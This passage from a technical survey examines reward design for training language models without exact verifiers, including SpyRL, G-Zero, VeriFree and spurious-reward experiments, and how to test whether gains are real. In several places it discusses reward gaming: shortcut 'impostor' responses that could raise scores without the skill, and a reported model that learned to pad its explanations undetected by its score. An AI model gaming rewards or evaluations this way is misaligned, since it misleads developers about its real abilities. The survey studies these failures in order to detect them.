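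The method could extend to other work in which a critic can point to a specific fault, such as a misread statute in a legal memo or a missing control group in a research plan, and a second reader can confirm it. It is less useful for faults that have no particular location. If an essay is accurate and well organised but contains no interesting ideas, the critic can't cite a line for the meta-verifier to check, and the essay would receive full marks under the rule in step 5.

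## Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

When a judge scores an essay, its mistakes become errors in the reward. Instead of scoring quality, a developer can train the model on a different task that has an exact answer but is hard to do well without the skill the developer wants. *SPIRAL*, for example, has models play zero-sum games against improving versions of themselves to strengthen their reasoning. The rules of a game determine who won, but winning may not require the skill the developer wants, and few existing games require a good summary or story.

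### Finding the uninformed writer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, designed a game for this purpose. They call the general method reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). The system makes a hidden choice, has the policy do the ordinary task, and then asks a question about that choice which players have to answer from the finished work. Because the system recorded its choice, it can check the answers exactly. Their game, SpyRL, adapts the party game "Who Is the Spy?". With government reports to summarise, a round runs like this:

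1. The system picks one of five players at random as the spy and records the choice.
2. Four players, the civilians, receive the full report. The spy's copy has one continuous stretch masked, 20% of the text.
3. All five write a summary under the same instructions.
4. Each player reads the five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
5. A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 if not. The writers lose reward for the votes they receive.

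If the spy receives m_u votes, civilian j receives m_j, and the four civilians average m̄, the writers' rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta\,(m_u-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda\,(m_j-\bar m)$$

Suppose the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two, and β and λ are both 1. The spy's reward is −2.5, the civilian with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three civilians get 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero. Because the spy has a harder job, the system then subtracts the average reward for each role from the rewards of players in that role. Without that step, training on a mathematical version of the game made the model worse.

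Training updates the voters until they find the spy about 90% of the time, then updates the writers until the voters' error rate reaches 40%, and then returns to the voters. Alternating this way raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.4 to 50.8, while updating both at once lowered it to 35.3.

On GovReport, the collection of government reports used in training, SpyRL raised Qwen3-4B's ROUGE-L score from 30.2 to 36.7, while Absolute Zero's method reached 33.2. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's summary. In a blind test of story writing, ten PhD students ranked stories by four models on 400 prompts. They ranked SpyRL above the untrained model on 80% of prompts from WritingPrompts, which it had trained on, and on 85% of prompts from a second set. Only one student read the stories for each prompt, so the test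 doesn't measure how much readers agree.

SpyRL performed about as well as a policy trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o, winning 48.9% of comparisons on one set and 48.2% on the other. The rubric scores cost about $900, whereas SpyRL's game needs no outside judge. However, SpyRL may have had an advantage, because its standard run lasts 100 iterations and the rubric run lasted only 50.

### Errors that all the players share

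Only the votes are checked against the record. The writers' rewards depend on what the voters believe, and the paper's algorithm listing labels them non-verifiable. SpyRL therefore uses an exact check to train a judge of the writing, not to check the writing itself. This is still useful because the judge keeps learning from the current policy's work. On MATH-500, the full game raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 72.3% when the voters were frozen, and 71.6% when there was no spy and the votes therefore had no true answer.

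Wang and colleagues also tested whether votes reflect writing quality. In 100 games for each kind of writing, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to texts that drew more votes. But the rankings included the spy's text, which should be both weaker and more likely to draw votes, so some of this correlation would appear even if votes could not distinguish better from worse texts among the informed writers.

The voters' instructions for stories list shallow content, weak structure and low creativity as signs of a spy, which amounts to a short rubric. None of the paper's ablations removes this list, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the hidden identity and how much from the written criteria. The instructions also state that the spy saw no prompt, but the paper's main text and the model card, *SpyRL Qwen3 4B Writing*, describe a prompt with 20% masked. A spy with no prompt would be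 much easier to find, because its story would probably be about something else.

When all the writers make the same mistake, none of them loses reward for it. Suppose a report says that a programme's costs rose 12% over three years, and all five summaries say 12% a year. The mistake gives voters no reason to suspect one writer more than another. Shared mistakes are likely, because the same policy writes all five summaries. A writer who reads the figure correctly might even attract votes, since the voters' list for stories also includes disagreement with the others as a reason for suspicion. And because the writers' rewards always add up to zero, a developer can't use their average to tell whether the summaries are getting better or worse.

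The game may also reward a civilian for proving that it read the whole report rather than for using good judgment. A civilian can do this by filling its summary with exact names and figures, which might also raise ROUGE-L because more of the source's wording would overlap with the reference. The human test covered only stories, so it does not rule this out for summaries.

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng et al., 2026) describes a similar danger when a model writes its own checks for science questions: the checks can agree with one another without separating right answers from wrong ones. The method starts with labels for 1% to 10% of the questions. The reward for a proposed check, such as working backwards from the answer, is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but the reward becomes negative if the check also rejects a correct solution. A check that rejects four of five wrong solutions gets 0.8,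 or −0.8 if it also rejects a correct one, and a check that passes everything gets 0. Agreement alone therefore brings no reward in this first stage, although the checks remain fallible because a separate language model applies them. In the second stage, which has no labels, agreement again decides which solutions count as right.

### G-Zero: a hint in place of a verifier

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, go further and drop the exact check. A proposer writes a request, such as a resignation email, together with a hint about how to handle it well. A second model, the generator, answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the generator has seen the hint:

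$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\right]$$

Here q is the request, h is the hint, and a is the unassisted answer, which has T tokens. If the tokens' average log-probability is −0.9 without the hint and −1.1 with it, δ is 0.2. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The generator then answers again with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer the assisted answer to the unassisted one even without the hint.

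The method has no verifier and instead assumes that a hint makes an answer better. A large δ shows only that the hint would have changed the answer, which a false or eccentric hint can also do. For example, telling the generator to write the resignation email in rhyme would probably give a high δ and a worse email. δ is therefore an intrinsic reward and has the same weakness as other intrinsic rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best available policy, but the proof assumes that the assisted answers they keep are mostly better, so it doesn't show that hints improve answers.

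After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven measures are versions of one instruction-following test. On open-ended conversation, Llama rose from 24.12 to 27.86, while Qwen fell from 8.94 to 8.47.

G-Zero's proposer tries to maximise δ, but the generator trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. When the researchers used the upper half in the first round instead, the average reached 34.04, barely above the untrained model. They suspect that some high-δ hints give the answer away. Two rounds are too few to tell whether G-Zero avoids the collapse seen in longer runs of self-graded training.

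### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions in law, medicine or business have a reference answer but no program that can recognise every correct way of stating it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, therefore skip the comparison. Their method, VeriFree, has the policy write its reasoning z for question x, puts the reference answer y* in place of the policy's own, and uses the probability of that answer as the reward:

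$$r=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

If exactly one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from exact matching. Suppose a policy writes the reference answer 60% of the time after a given piece of reasoning. Exact matching gives a reward of 1 for those samples and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.6. VeriFree gives 0.6 directly, which removes the randomness of sampling the final answer.

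The equivalence ends when several answers are correct. Suppose the reference is "8/5", and two pieces of reasoning lead to these probabilities:

| | "8/5" | "1.6" | Wrong answers | Average reward if both forms count | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

B is the better reasoning, but training will favour A, because VeriFree gives no credit for a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. In mathematics the policy can learn which form the answer keys use, but prose answers have no standard form to learn. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, the results improved only slightly. Longer answers also have tiny probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a 100-token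 answer about 0.00003. VeriFree trained only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

Within that range, the method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a specialised verifier model raised it to 65.9%. The smaller models came within half a point of their verifier-trained counterparts.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) makes the reward less sensitive to wording by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. With token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects only what the reasoning added. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, against 52.6 with a rule-based checker and 49.4 with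 VeriFree.

However, averaging gives up the equivalence with exact matching. Suppose the reference is "increases by 12 percent" and the policy puts nearly all its probability on "decreases" as the first word. "Increases" might get a probability of 0.05, but the three tokens after it are then easy to predict, at perhaps 0.95 each. The average is 0.73 for reasoning that reached the opposite conclusion, while the product is 0.04. Subtracting the score without reasoning should remove much of this credit, because those three tokens are easy to predict with or without the reasoning. A later method, *DARL* (2026), aims to encourage more diverse answers under this kind of reward.

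These methods do not need a verifier, but someone must still supply the right answer. This makes them much safer than rewarding a model's confidence in its own answer, but they cannot be used on questions that nobody has answered yet.

### Rewards that the world settles later

Some of those questions will get answers in time, such as who wins an election, whether a drug works in a trial, or whether a redesigned page sells more. A developer can record the policy's prediction and compute the reward when the result arrives. For a forecast p of an event, a common choice is 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 1 earns 0.70, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving its honest estimate.

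The reward is accurate on average but very noisy. In the same example, a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.78 on average, only 0.01 less than the perfect forecast of 0.7. On any single question, the gap is either 0.07 in favour of 0.7 or 0.13 against it, so the true difference reaches two standard errors only after more than 300 independent questions of this kind. Extra rollouts do not help, because every rollout for a question shares the same outcome. When the 70% event fails to happen, GRPO reinforces the lowest forecasts in the group, however large the group is. To reduce the noise, a developer needs more questions, preferably about unrelated events.

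Forecasting also delays the reward. If a question takes three months to settle, the policy that made the forecast is out of date by the time its reward arrives. Developers can use past events instead, but only those that happened after the model's training data ends, and any search tool has to exclude pages written after the event, since even one could let the model look up the outcome instead of predicting it.

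Using experiments to produce rewards adds a cost for each measurement. A standard SpyRL run scores 1,024 rollouts in each of 100 iterations, or about 102,000 in total. At $10 per measured outcome, the rewards would cost about $1 million, whereas the GPT-4o rubric scores cost less than two cents each. Measured outcomes are therefore more practical as an occasional test of a cheaper reward than as the reward for every rollout. They can also mislead, because even an exact count of clicks on a headline doesn't show whether the headline was fair to the article.

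### Can the score rise without the skill?

Before training on any substitute task, a developer can look for the laziest response that might score well, and then measure its score. Each of these rewards suggests a different impostor:

| Reward | Impostor to test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in SpyRL | A string of exact names and figures from the whole report | Voters suspect it less than a good summary |
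| δ in G-Zero | A false or irrelevant hint | It earns as much as a useful one |
| Probability of the reference answer | Reasoning copied from another question | It scores higher than no reasoning at all |
| Forecast score | The historical frequency of similar events, given every time | The trained policy does no better |

If an impostor does well, the score can rise without the skill, and a model will probably learn the same shortcut or a better one in training. The developer should change the task before training on it. If the impostors do badly, that is weaker evidence that the task is sound, because the test covers only the shortcuts that someone thought of. The test also misses errors that can persist without raising anyone's score, such as the shared misreading of "12% over three years". To find those, someone has to compare a sample of the summaries with the reports.

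## Testing whether the gains are real and transfer

A model's test score can rise because the model gained an ability, but also because it uses an old one more often, recalls test questions from its original training, or writes its answers where the marking program looks for them. Experiments in which the reward carried no information show how large these other effects can be.

### Learning from coin tosses

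In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer key with much worse sources of reward. One run gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. A third used a format reward, given to any response that put something in the answer box, right or wrong.

| Model | MATH-500 | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
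|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.4% | | |
| Untrained, made to start its answer with Python | 64.4% | +15.0 | |
| Trained on format rewards | 63.2% | +13.8 | +10.3 |
| Trained on random rewards | 70.8% | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 73.5% | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Trained on correct labels | 78.5% | +29.1 | +15.3 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did on MATH-500. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Correct labels had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The effect also depended on the model. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct labels, and random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

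The second row of the table suggests where some of the gain came from. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in only 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Much of the apparent learning was therefore a switch to a method that Qwen already used well.

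### Three explanations and a complication

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of GRPO's clipping rule. Without clipping, the effects of these rewards should cancel out, since they favour no answer over any other. With the usual setting, the rule stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, so clipping never restricts its rise. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and random updates gradually reinforce what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, they did not see the same rise within 650 steps, although other runs without it went up or down by chance.

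Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs are stronger evidence than the calculation, because the ordinary part pushes in random directions and tends to cancel out, while a small bias in one direction adds up over many updates.

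A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave marginal gains at best. These results are strong evidence of contamination in MATH-500, but weaker evidence that contamination explains the whole effect, because the arithmetic runs also used a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Moving to a newer Qwen model may not avoid the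 problem, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B.

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, the strength of the model. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not. They argue that a strong model makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. Their formula for the expected damage, when c of G rollouts are correct, is

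$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the formula gives 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or two are correct, so damage can be low for weak models as well as strong ones. The formula measures how much useful signal the model loses compared with a perfect verifier, so it cannot explain why a model would improve. The Llama result does not rule out contamination either, because Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

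Newer experiments complicate all three accounts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained successive versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems, which rules out memorised test questions as the source of any gains. The version from the end of the first stage of OLMo-2's original training gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. In a slightly later version, which had received some training on more specialised data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain, and the effect appeared in some later versions but not others.

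Mao and colleagues also trained the earlier and later versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version still gained more, so the quality of the responses can't be the only cause. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so the model probably learned a way of answering.

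The most plausible explanation is that random rewards can strengthen habits a model already has, and the score rises when those habits suit the test. The habit may be writing code, recalling a solution or finishing an answer properly. Whatever the mechanism, a run with random rewards shows how much the score can rise without checking any answers. On MATH-500, training with the answer key raised the score only 7.7 points more than training with random rewards.

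### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a gain that depends on correct rewards may come only from problems the model could already solve some of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

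Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%, but its pass@256 is about 96%, because it has a 92% chance of solving even the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 51%. GRPO can easily have this effect. With groups of 16 attempts, only 15% of groups initially include a success on the harder problem, so the policy gets few chances to learn from it.

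With so many attempts, a model may reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a grade-school set. The base and trained models each solved 25 of these questions. The base model gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR as then practised makes a model more efficient at finding reasoning the base model can already produce but adds no new reasoning, whereas distillation can bring in new reasoning from a teacher.

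Work from 2026 mostly confirms the pattern but disputes that conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others as training continued, which hid the gains in the total. Limiting updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that models rely on features they already have and improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what they can solve, but it also makes them forget how to solve easier ones.

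Scale does not remove the limit, though it may shift it. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models by giving them teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve. Because the new reasoning came from the teacher, this result supports Yue and colleagues' point about distillation as much as it challenges their point about RLVR. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

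Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256, so a problem that looks unsolvable may be one the model rarely solves. On balance, the evidence suggests that RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. It also adds a smaller number of solvable problems, though later training may reverse some of these gains. AI systems can still make new discoveries, such as OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, although that result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

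Whether the trained model is better than the base model depends on how people will use it. Someone who asks once benefits from the trained model's reliability, but a system that samples hundreds of proofs and checks them all with Lean may do worse with it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model solved that the trained model no longer solves.

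### From code to mathematics

Absolute Zero makes the most striking claim of transfer in self-play. Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models only on code problems the models had written themselves. The average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for the general-purpose model and 15.2 for the coding model. Other groups' models trained on curated code problems gained an average of only 0.65 points.

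The starting models explain part of that contrast. The coding model began 3.6 points below the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 above it, so most of its extra gain came from its lower start. Some comparison models, such as Code-R1, started from instruction-tuned models, which already follow directions and answer formats and so had less to gain. The method's much smaller gain with Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that the starting model matters.

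Shao and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhao and colleagues also used, improved clearly on MATH-500 under every reward except random ones, even when the reward was based on wrong labels. Before training, it wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, although it was more accurate in ordinary language, and almost all of its average gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. Self-play may have improved its mathematics partly through a similar change of method. Training the same model with a format reward would show how much of the improvement came from such a change. Until someone does this, the 10.9-point gain is good evidence that code practice can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, but weak evidence that programming teaches mathematics.

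Studies of more domains suggest that pretraining largely determines where transfer happens. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but needed direct practice to improve at logic, simulation and tables. The researchers link this difference to how often each domain appears in the pretraining data. By that account, transfer from code to mathematics is one of the easiest cases.

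Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. When they trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning preserved or improved its other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them. This fits the pass@k evidence, because a policy that stays close to its base model forgets less as well as learning little that is new.

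### How much of the transfer is format

Transfer results are also open to doubt when they depend on a program finding the answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model states in its final sentence that the answer is B, and the trained model puts B in the answer box. Both are right, but a program that reads only the box marks the base model wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the program read only the box, but by 9.8 points when it read both forms in the same outputs.

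Lyu repeated this comparison for four pairs of base and trained models with 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from the format. When language models read the responses instead, the format's share was 77%. Asking for the box in the prompt lowered the share only from 82% to 79%.

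Lyu chose the prompts and applied some marking programs to benchmarks they were not written for, so the 82% does not estimate the error in published scores. The effect almost vanished for a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, whose base model used the box when asked. It was also close to zero on free-form mathematics marked by programs that read the box, because both models in each pair already used it. This problem may therefore affect Absolute Zero's mathematics gains less than gains on general multiple-choice tests. Still, the 4.0 points that remained are a more realistic guide to how far mathematics training carried over in these small models.

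### Transfer to work without an exact check

Stories and summaries have no single correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge them. In the SpyRL experiments, readers also preferred the trained model's stories on a set of prompts it had not trained on, so the skill carried over to new prompts for the same kind of writing. The separate gain on government reports came from training on summarising. Neither result measures transfer between summaries and stories, which would require training on one and testing on the other.

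Other evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks can fail to improve skills that can't be checked. As the section on documents reported, web searches supported a smaller share of DeepSeek-R1's claims than of its non-reasoning counterpart's. Bad habits can also transfer more clearly than good ones. Arunkumar and colleagues trained their models on artificial access policies, then tested them on 14 real ones. The model trained on the exact reward showed no significant gain, while the model that had learned to pad its explanations kept doing so, although its average score didn't reveal the padding.

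### Exams and paid work

The leading models also do much better on tests with exact answers than on open-ended work. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to results Anthropic published in November. The index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the published results, 41.3%.

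Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two scored roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

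These results show that a near-perfect mathematics score poorly predicts performance on a client's project or a research report. We would expect this if training mainly improved skills that a program can check, but the results can't establish that the rewards caused the gap. Paid projects are longer than exam questions, have less complete instructions, and involve more files and tools. The graders also apply a different standard. The developers don't publish enough about their training to separate these causes, and a single model's scores on two tests provide no control.

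The gap also changes over time. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard, and the top score rose more than sixteenfold over about the next year. Better rewards for open-ended work may have contributed, but so may larger models, better tools and more training on long tasks. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer would have to train copies of the same base model with different rewards, keeping the tasks and compute the same, and compare their results on real work.

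### Designing the test

Suppose a developer has trained a model on self-made code problems and wants to claim that its reasoning has improved in general. The following tests could prove the claim wrong:

1. Give the untrained model a good prompt and a few worked examples. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat this baseline, which needs no training.
2. Use questions written after the model's training data ends, or generate new ones. On older benchmarks, show the model part of each question and see whether it can complete the rest.
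3. Mark the stored outputs with a second program that accepts answers in any clear form, and have people read a sample of the disagreements.
4. Repeat the training on models from several families. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.
5. For each family, add runs with random rewards and with format rewards, and repeat them. If half of all random-reward runs produce a large gain, as in one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a single run will miss the effect half the time, while four runs will all miss it only 6% of the time.
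6. Test at least one kind of task that the training did not include, and have people grade a sample of real work without knowing which model produced it.
7. Report the results problem by problem, with one attempt and with many. If a model gains 60 of 500 problems and loses 40, its score rises by 4 points, with a standard error of about 2. The average alone would hide the 40 losses.

The fifth step requires 36 training runs, four for each combination of three model families and three kinds of reward. The first three steps should come first because they require no training runs. If the gain disappears when the untrained model gets a better prompt or a fairer grading program, the remaining steps are unnecessary.
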